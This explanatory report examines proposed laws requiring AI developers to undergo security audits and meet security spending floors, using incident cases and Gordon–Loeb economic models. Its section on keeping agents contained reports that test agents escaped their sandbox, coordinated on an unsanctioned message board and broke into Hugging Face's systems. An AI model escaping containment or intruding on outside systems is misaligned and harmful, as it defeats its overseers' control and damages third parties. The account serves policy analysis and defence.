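# Mandatory security audits and minimum security spending for AI developers

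## What the obligations are and why they are proposed

Governments can require AI developers to undergo security audits and spend a minimum amount on security. In an audit, an independent party examines how well a company protects its systems. The spending minimum can be a set sum or a set share of a larger sum. Lawmakers mostly intend these requirements for frontier developers, which are companies that train models above a legal threshold of computing power, often 10^26 operations.

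Both duties concern information security. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a 2022 essay by Ladish and Heim, uses the definition from the US standards institute NIST, which is protecting information and systems from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". Every software company has this problem, but it takes an unusual form for AI developers because so much of what they own fits into one file.

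### What there is to protect

A trained model is made up of its weights, learned numbers stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model. A 2024 study of weight security by RAND, an American research institute, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they condense the data, algorithms and computing power that went into training. Stealing them avoids the cost of training, which for a frontier model is hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field.

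The theft of a model can also harm people other than its owner. Many of the safeguards that keep a commercial model from helping someone build a weapon, for example, are in the weights themselves, so a thief can train them away and pass the altered model on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that such a person also escapes the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies to be careful. Once a model has been stolen, the company cannot recall it.

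Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that code and unpublished research ideas, which he called "algorithmic secrets", needed protection even sooner than model weights did. He guessed that they could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger, or more. They are also harder to secure, because somebody can leave with an idea in their head. People familiar with OpenAI's practices, cited in The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, said that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects.

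Attackers can also target the systems around the model, including training clusters, cloud accounts, staff laptops and software from outside suppliers. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, and Ladish and Heim reckoned that each had a laptop and some access to the models that an attacker could exploit. The Linux kernel, a common component, has more than 20 million lines of code, any of which may contain a flaw. Intruders could do harm without stealing anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts malicious changes to a model among the things an insider could do. Developers also run sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where they let a model act to test what it can do.

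### Who might take it

The adversaries usually listed are criminals, insiders and foreign states. Ladish and Heim judged that defending against ordinary cybercriminals is difficult but not extraordinarily so, while defending against a state is extremely difficult. Their examples also show that a successful attack can be cheap. Pegasus, spyware that took over iPhones without the victim clicking anything, cost its government customers millions of dollars, while the people who hijacked famous Twitter accounts in 2020 were probably teenagers who had tricked a few employees into giving up their credentials.

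The most concrete cases involve insiders. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Google software engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files on AI while he secretly worked for companies in China. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The Indian Express, citing a court filing, reports that the man was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. If the allegations in these two cases are true, insider threats and foreign interests cannot be sharply separated.

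Evidence about states and their companies is harder to interpret. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from three US agencies that six firms based in China had copied abilities from American models by distillation, which means querying a model on a huge scale and training another model on the answers. Distillation harms the developer, but the copier uses the model as a customer and never accesses its weights. Google's threat analysts reported the same kind of copying in February 2026, and SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) notes that they had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by the most advanced hacking groups.

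None of these cases involved a state stealing frontier weights. That is weak reassurance, since a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. It also finds that developers' commitments vary widely, from protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders to making no public security commitment. The argument for legal duties therefore rests more on the harm a theft would do, and on visible gaps in protection, than on a record of thefts.

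### Keeping the developer's own agents in

A newer security task is to keep AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own, inside their test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack.

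OpenAI's case is awkward for a regulator because the company did have controls, and one of them worked. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, its monitoring flagged odd traffic, which staff traced to a test of the same kind. The on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. A larger budget might have paid for stronger barriers, but it would not obviously have changed that decision, which depended on procedure and on who understood what they were seeing.

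### Why a law, when developers have so much to lose

Supporters of mandatory requirements argue that a company's own interest in guarding a model worth billions is not enough, because the company bears only part of the loss if the model is stolen, and security slows it down while its rivals keep going. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons, since a measure that makes research 10 per cent slower may hurt one laboratory in competition, though the country would be better off if every laboratory accepted it. If a rule bound all of them, no laboratory would fall behind the others by adopting the measure first.

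Some testimony supports him. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and The Indian Express reports that staff had warned OpenAI's management and board about lax controls since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. OpenAI says it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection. Former employees and anonymous colleagues are not neutral witnesses. But The Indian Express also reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, which suggests it was not satisfied with its earlier effort.

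There is a limit to what any duty on companies can achieve. Aschenbrenner did not believe that private firms could hold off a determined China even with a crash programme; he thought that only a government had the vetting powers and the expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that developers lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments hold, and that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Spending more would not provide these things right away. The prospects are much better against thieves like the Twitter hijackers, and a modest legal minimum could plausibly do some good there.

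### Audits, penetration tests and spending floors

In a security audit, an independent party examines whether an organisation's protections exist, work and meet a stated standard. The standard matters as much as the independence, because without a standard the auditor can only offer an opinion.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Auditors often order one, but their own work is different. An auditor might compare the list of people allowed to copy a model's weights with the list of people who actually can, while a penetration tester tries to copy them. A failed attempt shows only that the tester did not get in with the time and skill they had.

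A spending floor is a legal duty to spend at least a set amount or share on a stated purpose. If the floor is a share, the law has to name the base (what the share is a share of, such as training cost or revenue), the rate (the share itself) and the qualifying spending (what counts towards the total). Apart from adding paperwork, a floor changes what developers do only if it is higher than what they would have spent anyway. Such a floor is called binding.

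A legislator who wants better security can regulate spending, management or outcomes. The imagined statutes below, one sentence for each approach, show how the wording would differ.

- **Spending:** *A frontier developer shall spend on information security, in each financial year, no less than five per cent of its expenditure on computing power for training.*
- **Management:** *A frontier developer shall write a plan for the protection of its model weights, follow that plan, and demonstrate each year that it has done so.*
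- **Outcomes:** *A frontier developer shall protect its model weights so that an organised criminal group cannot copy them.*

An accountant can check the spending rule from the developer's books, if everyone agrees on which expenses count. But a developer can comply by buying expensive things that do not help. A management-based requirement, the term for the plan-and-follow rule, makes the firm think about its own risks, which it knows better than the legislator does, but the firm can faithfully follow a poor plan. An outcome-based requirement sets the result and leaves the means and the cost to the developer. It comes closest to what the public wants but is the hardest to verify, because a year without a known theft may be the result of good protection, luck, or an undetected theft. To write such a rule, a legislator needs a scale for ranking attackers, and RAND's security levels are the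 best-known attempt at one.

An audit checks compliance with a rule, so an audit duty can accompany any of these. Under a spending floor, the auditor would mostly read invoices. Under a management-based requirement, the auditor would compare the plan with daily practice. Under an outcome-based one, the auditor would have to judge, probably with the help of penetration tests, whether the attacker named in the law could get in. People who call for "mandatory audits" without naming the standard have not said which kind of rule they want, which is the larger choice.

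### How the idea developed

Concern about AI developers' security predates any bill on it. In 2022, Ladish and Heim asked people worried about the long-term dangers of AI to make this security a priority and invest in it, but did not ask for legislation. In April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy included information security requirements for frontier models in a list of twelve tentative ideas for US AI policy. That July, seven leading AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights, but they did not say how much they would spend.

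Aschenbrenner made a more forceful case in 2024, describing security at the leading laboratories as barely better than that of any start-up and predicting that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and the public evidence does not settle whether he was right. The distillation campaigns fit his description of a determined competitor, but they are not the espionage he had in mind. He called for measures including data centres with no connection to outside networks, security clearances for staff and constant penetration testing by the National Security Agency, but he did not propose a set share of spending for security.

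The demand for minimum spending has a separate origin. In October 2023, a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They were mainly concerned with how models behave, which securing the servers does little to improve.

### Two budgets that proposals tend to merge

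Security spending protects systems by paying for access controls, guarded buildings, staff vetting, monitoring and testers who try to break in. Safety research spending pays for work to make models behave as their developers intend and to check whether they do. A company can be excellent at one and poor at the other. For example, it can have well-guarded servers but run a model on them that deceives its users.

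The July 2026 incident shows why security and safety work are hard to separate in practice. Afterwards, OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes, less internet access and tighter control over who can reach the weights, which are plainly security measures. It also announced stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, which are plainly safety work. But OpenAI also put much more computing power into monitoring the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and an accountant could record that spending as either.

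The overlap between safety and security is a nuisance for an audit, but it matters much more for a spending floor. If a statute requires developers to spend ten per cent on "safety and security" together, a developer can meet the requirement entirely with research on model behaviour that it wanted to do anyway, and leave its model weights as exposed as before.

Some places have already passed laws requiring audits. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois Senate Bill 315 as the first law in the United States to require third-party safety auditors. As far as public sources show, requirements to spend a fixed share on security exist only as proposals.

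## How much security spending is enough

A legislator who wants to set a spending floor needs some idea of how much a developer should spend. Economists usually start with *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which models security spending by ordinary companies that have customer lists and strategic plans to protect. Nobody knows the inputs well enough to calculate a figure for an AI developer, but the model does separate the factors that should determine spending from those that are merely easy to measure.

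### The Gordon–Loeb model

In the model, one company makes a single decision about how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information. The potential loss, L, is the money the company would lose in a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. The company's expected loss before any extra spending is therefore vL.

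The company now spends an amount z, and the probability that an attempt succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S:

- If an attack could never have succeeded, spending leaves that probability at zero: S(z, 0) = 0.
- If the company spends nothing, nothing changes: S(0, v) = v.
- Every extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it, so the probability gets as close to zero as the company likes without reaching it.

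The benefit of the spending is the fall in expected loss, and the net benefit is what remains after paying for it:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)]L − z

The company should keep spending on security until one more dollar cuts its expected loss by only a dollar.

To get a more specific result, Gordon and Loeb needed formulas for S, so they tried two families, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how effectively spending improves security. They proved that for both families the best spending is always less than 1/e (e ≈ 2.718), or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. The best amount is often well below that. In the first family with β = 1, for example, it never exceeds 25 per cent.

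In the second family, it can be right to spend nothing on protecting information that is very easy to steal. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, the company should spend nothing if the initial chance of a successful attack is below roughly 10 per cent or above roughly 70 per cent. They had in mind cases like a company's plan to sell a division, which too many people know about for monitoring to do much good. The "algorithmic secrets" that Aschenbrenner worried about may be similar, in which case the money would be better spent on protecting the weights.

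### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose an attempt to steal the model succeeds with probability S = v/(0.1z + 1), where v is 0.2 and z is the developer's extra security spending in millions of dollars. An attempt then has a 20 per cent chance of success if the developer spends nothing extra and a 10 per cent chance if it spends $10 million. Suppose also that somebody is certain to try, so that L is the loss from a theft.

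If a theft would cost the developer $1,000 million, its expected loss is $200 million. For this formula, Gordon and Loeb's stopping rule gives

best z = (√(0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000) − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 34.7

The developer should spend about $34.7 million, which lowers the chance of theft to about 4.5 per cent. Each additional dollar would reduce its expected losses by less than a dollar.

Now suppose the theft would also cost other people $4 billion, because the thief removes the model's safeguards and sells it to criminals. The total loss to society is then $5 billion. By the same formula, the best amount to spend is $90 million, which reduces the chance of theft to 2 per cent.

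The developer has no financial reason to close that gap. Raising security spending from $34.7 million to $90 million costs it about $55 million and reduces its own expected losses by only about $25 million, while society's expected losses fall by about $124 million. This gap is the main economic argument for regulation, and it does not depend on developers being careless or ignorant, since the developer in this example has calculated its own costs and benefits correctly.

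Economists call the $4,000 million an external loss because it falls on people other than the decision-maker. Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added such losses to their model in 2015. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains that the sum of the private and external losses replaces L. The spending ceiling for society is then about 37 per cent of the combined expected loss, which can be many times the developer's own expected loss.

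One laboratory's security spending can also harm others. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended the model to include diversion, where protecting one target sends the attacker to another. If a thief who gives up on one laboratory robs another instead, part of the first laboratory's gain is the second's loss, so the public benefits less from the spending than the first laboratory does.

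### What the right amount depends on

The calculation does not include training cost. The best amount to spend on security depends on the expected loss and on how effectively spending reduces it. That effectiveness can change the answer a great deal. The table keeps the losses from the example and varies only the price of security.

| Spending that halves the chance of theft | Best for the developer | Best for society |
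|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $13.1 million | $30.6 million |
| $10 million (the example above) | $34.7 million | $90 million |
| $100 million | $41.4 million | $216.2 million |
| $1,000 million | nothing | nothing |

When security is cheap, a little money buys most of the protection. As security gets more expensive, the right amount to spend rises, until protection costs so much that it is no longer worth buying.

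This is also the input that researchers know least about. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* cites only one empirical test of the two families, a Japanese study of email viruses. The study favoured the second family, but Willemson thought the evidence weak because the researchers had compared only those two, and another formula might have fitted better. Email viruses also differ greatly from a foreign intelligence service's attempt to copy a model's weights.

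A floor based on training cost could therefore be too low or too high. Suppose two developers match the example, but one spent $500 million on training and the other $2,000 million. A floor of five per cent of training cost would require $25 million from the first, which is less than it would spend anyway out of self-interest. It would require $100 million from the second, which is more than the $90 million that is best for the public.

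Training cost is a rough proxy for the loss from a stolen model, because expensive models tend to be more capable, so they are worth more to steal and could do more harm. Research spending and revenue, the other candidate bases for a spending minimum, are also rough proxies.

### Where the 37 per cent rule fails

A ceiling of 37 per cent would be a poor argument against an ambitious spending floor, because it depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI developers.

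Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit on the best level of spending, about 37 per cent of the expected loss, applied to every formula that met their assumptions. Willemson showed that it does not in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006). He considered threats that a company can remove completely by spending enough, and constructed a formula within the original assumptions for which the best spending is close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the figure rose to close to 100 per cent.

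Kjell Hausken had already shown that optimal spending can exceed the ceiling, though he departed further from the model. In one of his versions, the first dollars achieve little, later ones achieve much more, and returns diminish only after that. The best policy is then to spend nothing on slightly vulnerable information and a substantial sum once the vulnerability passes a certain point. Strong protection for model weights plausibly works like this, since a half-finished isolated data centre protects nothing.

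Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov later showed that the 37 per cent rule does hold if each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. This condition reasonably describes adding more monitoring to a system that already has some, but it fits poorly where protection comes in large, indivisible pieces.

The original model is also limited because it treats the attacker as a fixed probability. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) instead models an attacker who weighs the cost of each attempt against the prize and can keep trying. In the main example, a successful breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1, and an attempt succeeds 75 per cent of the time if the defender spends nothing. As the defender's spending rises, the attacker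 at first tries harder, then finds attempts less worthwhile, and gives up when spending reaches about 6.9. Ebel and Mitra call this amount the price of deterrence.

With these figures, paying this amount is the defender's best choice, even though it is more than two-thirds of the potential loss. Gordon and Loeb's formula gives a recommended amount of about 1.7. An earlier paper on the same model, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), concludes that a defender may sensibly spend up to the whole potential loss.

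In the same model, if the prize were worth 1,000 to the attacker instead of 10, the cost of deterrence would rise to about 750, and no defender who stood to lose 10 would pay it. A government that wanted a frontier AI model for military reasons might be such an attacker. This fits Aschenbrenner's view that private companies cannot hold off a determined state by themselves. A spending minimum high enough to stop criminals could therefore make almost no difference to a state.

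Gordon and Loeb said their model was not intended for national assets or potentially catastrophic losses. It assumes that a company cares only about average outcomes, so a one per cent chance of losing $1,000 million is as bad as losing $10 million for certain. Few people view ruinous losses that way, and the more a decision-maker dislikes risk, the more it should spend. The worst outcomes people fear from stolen AI models are well outside the range Gordon and Loeb had in mind, so an estimate like the $90 million one is more likely to be too low than too high.

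The original model covers a single period, but security equipment lasts for years. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* extends the model over time and finds a higher efficient level of protection, because owning security assets costs less than the original model implies.

### When one company's security depends on another's

The discussion so far covers companies whose risk depends only on their own spending. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies companies that can also suffer from each other's weaknesses, with airline baggage as the main example.

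Suppose two airlines are each deciding whether to screen the bags they accept. An airline that does not screen has a 20 per cent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags. If the other airline does not screen either, it also faces a 10 per cent chance that a bomb arrives in a transferred bag, which nobody has time to check. Screening costs 185.

If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile because it costs 185 and removes an expected loss of 200. If the other airline does not, screening still leaves the risk from transferred bags, which brings the total expected cost to 285. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 280, because the two risks partly overlap and a plane can only be destroyed once. So each airline will screen only if it expects the other to. Both can end up not screening, at an expected cost of 280 each, even though each would pay only 185 if both screened.

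Computer networks are worse, because an intruder who gets into one machine can often reach all the others. With Kunreuther and Heal's probabilities and two machines, an owner who expects no one else to invest will still pay for protection that costs less than 180. With ten machines, that limit falls to about 77 by their formula, and it approaches zero as the network grows.

Under this argument for regulation, unlike the one about external losses, the regulated companies themselves benefit. A rule that forced both airlines to screen would leave each of them 95 better off, so they should welcome it. The developer in the earlier example would be about $31 million worse off under a rule that made it spend $90 million, and would probably fight it. Kunreuther and Heal also discuss ways to solve the airlines' problem without directly ordering them to screen, including fines, liability for damage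 to others, and an industry association that shuns careless members. If there is a rule, they suggest enforcing it through independent inspections combined with insurance.

AI developers depend on each other's security even though they don't share a network. If a thief has already stolen a comparable model from a rival, a developer and the public both gain less when it guards its own model. Developers have made this point themselves.

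### Evidence that developers spend too little

Companies rarely publish what they spend on security, so the best evidence is the threats they say they protect against. RAND's security levels provide a scale for comparing these claims, from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the most capable states when they make a target a top priority.

In 2025, none of the three best-known American developers had a concrete public plan to reach SL5:

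- Google DeepMind recommended protections between about SL2 and SL4, keeping SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement.
- OpenAI described a "High" security standard but did not say which attackers it was supposed to stop.
- Anthropic said that it had put in place a standard that would stop most attackers, but the standard excluded state programmes aimed specifically at the company and some insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. It intended to protect later models from states but had not specified how.

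Anthropic's exception for insiders is larger than it looks, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access. If many insiders can use a system, it is also open to many outsiders.

All three companies gave much the same reply in their policies, that strong security at one laboratory achieves little if the others do not match it. This is the same problem the airlines face. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable protection. In that case, OpenAI promised to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the competitor, and Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation.

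As of late 2026, AI developers have moved in different directions on security. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, shifted engineers to security work in August, though only after the Hugging Face break-in.

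Falling short of SL5 does not prove that developers spend too little. Under the model, a developer should stop adding protection when more would cost more than it saves, and SL5 would be very expensive, mostly because it would slow research down. It may not be worth it for current AI models. But a company would have to start well before it needs SL5, because the work would probably take a couple of years even in a hurry, and the public plans showed little sign of an early start.

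The companies' own explanations are stronger evidence of a shortfall. When a developer says it would protect its models better if its rivals did the same, it implies that it would choose more security under a common rule than it has now. Nobody outside the companies can say how large the shortfall is in dollars, which a legislator would need to know to set a spending minimum.

A minimum spending requirement also does not make developers accept slower research. If delay is the main drawback of good security, a developer could meet any spending requirement and still refuse the measures that would slow it down.

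### Could better security make matters worse?

Some people doubt that better security at leading laboratories is good. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks readers to imagine a world in which anyone can steal any model. Companies would have little reason to race, because nobody could profit from training a model. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a very powerful system could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be enormous. If the real world is somewhere in between, each improvement in security makes racing a little more attractive.

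On this view, theft has an external benefit in the Gordon–Loeb model because it spreads power. If that benefit were large enough, the right amount of security for society could be lower than what developers choose for themselves, and a spending minimum would do harm.

The post notes that if the argument were right, investors would be unwilling to fund advanced AI while states could probably steal it, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One likely explanation is that a theft does not wipe out the developer's profits. The thief still needs a lot of computing power to run the model, and the developer keeps its customers and can train a better one. If weak security has not discouraged investment so far, it is hard to see why keeping it weak would slow the race now.

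Model theft can also speed up a race between developers. A developer with a secure lead of several months could use some of that time for testing. If a competitor can steal each new model as soon as it exists, the developer loses its lead and the extra time for testing. This matters most for models that speed up AI research, because whoever steals one can use it to build the next model.

The author also left misuse out of the argument, and accepted that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries about it. If a model is easy to steal, criminals can get it as well as rival governments, and criminals can do damage with it without being in the race.

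The objection is more persuasive when applied to a distant future in which one well-guarded system might give its owner overwhelming power. Security would then protect the owner's advantage as well as everyone else's safety, and a law that only made the system harder to steal would not restrain the company or government that held it.

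## What the percentage is taken of

No company records its expected loss from a theft in its accounts, so a legislator who wants to set a percentage has to take it of something an accountant can find. The main candidates for this base are:

- the compute cost of the final training run, which is the run that produces the released model
- the cost of all computing power for research and development
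- total spending on AI research, which adds staff, data and outside contractors
- revenue

### One per cent of four different amounts

Suppose the developer in the earlier example spends $500 million on its final training run and $5 billion on all research computing for the year, including that run. It spends another $2 billion on research staff and data, bringing its total research spending to $7 billion, and has revenue of $20 billion.

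Without a floor, this developer spends $34.7 million on security, while the best amount for society is $90 million. The total cost to society is the security spending, z, plus the expected loss that remains. In millions of dollars:

total social cost = z + 1,000/(0.1z + 1)

| Base | Size of base | Floor at 1% | Developer then spends | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $500 million | $5 million | $34.7 million | $258 million |
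| Research computing | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $217 million |
| All research spending | $7 billion | $70 million | $70 million | $195 million |
| Revenue | $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $248 million |

The total cost to society is lowest, at $190 million, when the developer spends $90 million on security. A $5 million floor has no effect because the developer already spends more than that. A $50 million floor saves society about $42 million. A $200 million floor is above the optimum but still slightly better than no floor, because the developer spends about $165 million more and society's expected loss falls by about $176 million. These figures assume that the developer spends the required money as usefully as the money it would spend voluntarily.

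If a legislator knew that $90 million was the right floor, they could set it as 18 per cent of the final run, 1.8 per cent of research computing or 0.45 per cent of revenue, so the table does not show that research spending is a better base than revenue. The choice of base matters because the same rate has to apply to several developers for years. It determines how the floor changes as a developer grows and how easily the developer can lower it.

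A minimum based on revenue can quickly diverge from one based on computing spending. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion and spent at least $1.20 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). One per cent of either was about $12 million. In the first half of 2026, one per cent of revenue was $163 million, and one per cent of spending on that computing was about $59 million.

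### Who can measure each base, and how a developer can shrink it

A developer can forecast the cost of its final training run before training starts and knows the actual cost before the model goes on sale. Outsiders can only estimate it from the number of operations and the price of chips. This cost is also the easiest base to shrink, because most of the work of making a model already happens outside the final run.

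The latest figures on how AI developers divide their research computing budgets come from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Final training runs took 9.6 per cent of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data (training material that a model generates), basic research and models that were never released. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed these costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

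These estimates are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent if its Hailuo models are excluded, and Denain and Wu could only place the training cost of one of those models between $5 million and $51 million. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong for final runs to make up most of the spending at any of the three companies. The illustrative developer's accounts follow the OpenAI estimate, which was about $500 million out of $5 billion. OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion for all its computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

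A developer's final training run can shrink while the company grows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research computing was heading from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A minimum for security spending based on the final run would probably have fallen just as OpenAI had more to protect.

Research computing is harder to hide, at least when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud company can confirm the bills. Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing in 2024, so at the end of that year a regulator could have checked nearly all of the company's computing this way. But the same chips also serve customers. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, as Tom's Hardware reports, does not disclose how it decides the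 split. A spending floor would give a developer a reason to label borderline work as serving customers. For example, code that a model writes for the company's own engineers may end up in a product, an experiment or both.

If the percentage were taken of computing spending alone, a developer could lower its required security spending by paying people to write training data instead of generating it with a model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while human-written data is expensive and takes none. Total research spending includes the cost of both, so the developer would gain much less by switching.

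The broader base includes staff costs, which are open to dispute because a developer could reclassify researchers as product staff or general overhead. Financial auditors already examine the accounts of listed companies, but only after the period has ended, and outsiders see much less of a private company's accounts. When Epoch AI used press reports to break down Anthropic's 2025 spending, it could attribute $4.1 billion of roughly $9.7 billion to training models but could not separate the cost of staff.

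Revenue is the easiest of the four bases to check. Auditors examine it, listed companies report it every quarter, and a company that wants investors has little reason to hide it. However, Anthropic's revenue includes the cut that cloud resellers take, which it records as a marketing cost. A company that recorded only its own share would have a smaller base from the same sales. A company that earns most of its money from advertising would want to count only its AI revenue, which again raises the problem of dividing shared accounts. A laboratory with a powerful model but no customers would not have to spend anything on security.

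Revenue can also change too quickly for a floor set once a year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so a floor of one per cent of the previous year's revenue would have required it to spend $46 million on security in 2026. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and one per cent of that is $332 million. A law could use the current year's revenue instead, but the developer would not know the required minimum until the year was over.

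### Which work counts towards a model's cost

If the percentage is taken of a model's cost, there needs to be a rule for which work counts toward that model. Casper and colleagues wrote their principles for laws that use cost or computing power as a threshold, but a spending floor raises the same problems. They start by counting all the technical work a developer does for a project, even if the released model could have existed without it.

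**Failed runs and experiments.** Training runs crash and restart from a saved copy, and developers often train several versions and keep the best. Casper and colleagues would count all of this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, recommended in 2024 that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated computation and abandoned branches. But failed runs teach a developer what to avoid, and that knowledge is worth stealing, which weakens the case for leaving them out. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost. For the illustrative developer, the strictest count could be as low as $500 million and the broadest as high as $5 billion, a difference that could determine whether the spending floor improves security.

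When a "student" model is distilled from a "teacher" model, Casper and colleagues would count the cost of developing both, along with the computing that generates synthetic data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues object that this total left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had used to improve V3 by distillation. If the base covered only released models, a developer could keep an expensive teacher out of it by releasing only a cheap student, even though the teacher's weights would be the more valuable ones to steal.

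**Models built on other people's models.** Developers often start from a model that somebody else has put online for free. Casper and colleagues would leave out that model's cost, partly because it can't be reliably determined. Leaving it out also makes sense for a minimum on security spending, since there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download. They would count anything the developer buys, including queries to another company's model. They also suggest counting the cost of a half-finished model that the developer itself openly released within, say, six months before starting a project that builds on it.

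One company could train a base model and a sister company could finish it, so that neither bears the full cost. Casper and colleagues therefore treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer.

Some cases stay unclear under any of these rules. A training technique that comes out of basic research may improve every model a company makes for years, and no formula correctly divides its cost among them. Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates if the developer files an itemised report that gives reasons for each estimate and exemption and that an auditor can check.

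They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing a model for national security dangers, to avoid discouraging it. The exemption makes more sense for a threshold than for a floor. A dollar spent on testing could push a developer over a threshold and trigger a whole set of duties, whereas under a one per cent floor it adds one cent to required security spending. That saving seems too small to justify disputes over which tests also made the model more capable.

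### The price of a chip-hour

Even if everyone agrees on which work to count, they can disagree about what it cost. Denain and Wu convert computing into money with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a developer achieves in practice. For ordinary training, Denain and Wu use a range of roughly 15 to 35 per cent, with prices of about $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a chip capable of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. By their formula, the same run of 10^26 operations costs about $120 million with high utilisation and cheap chips, and about $560 million with low utilisation and expensive ones.

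A law can measure computing costs using either the price the developer paid or a market price. Invoices document the price paid, but that price depends on the terms of the deal. Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing through short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that this cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. Anthropic's suppliers also include Amazon and Google, which invest in the company and resell its models. Such a supplier could charge less for computing and make up the difference through its investment or resales.

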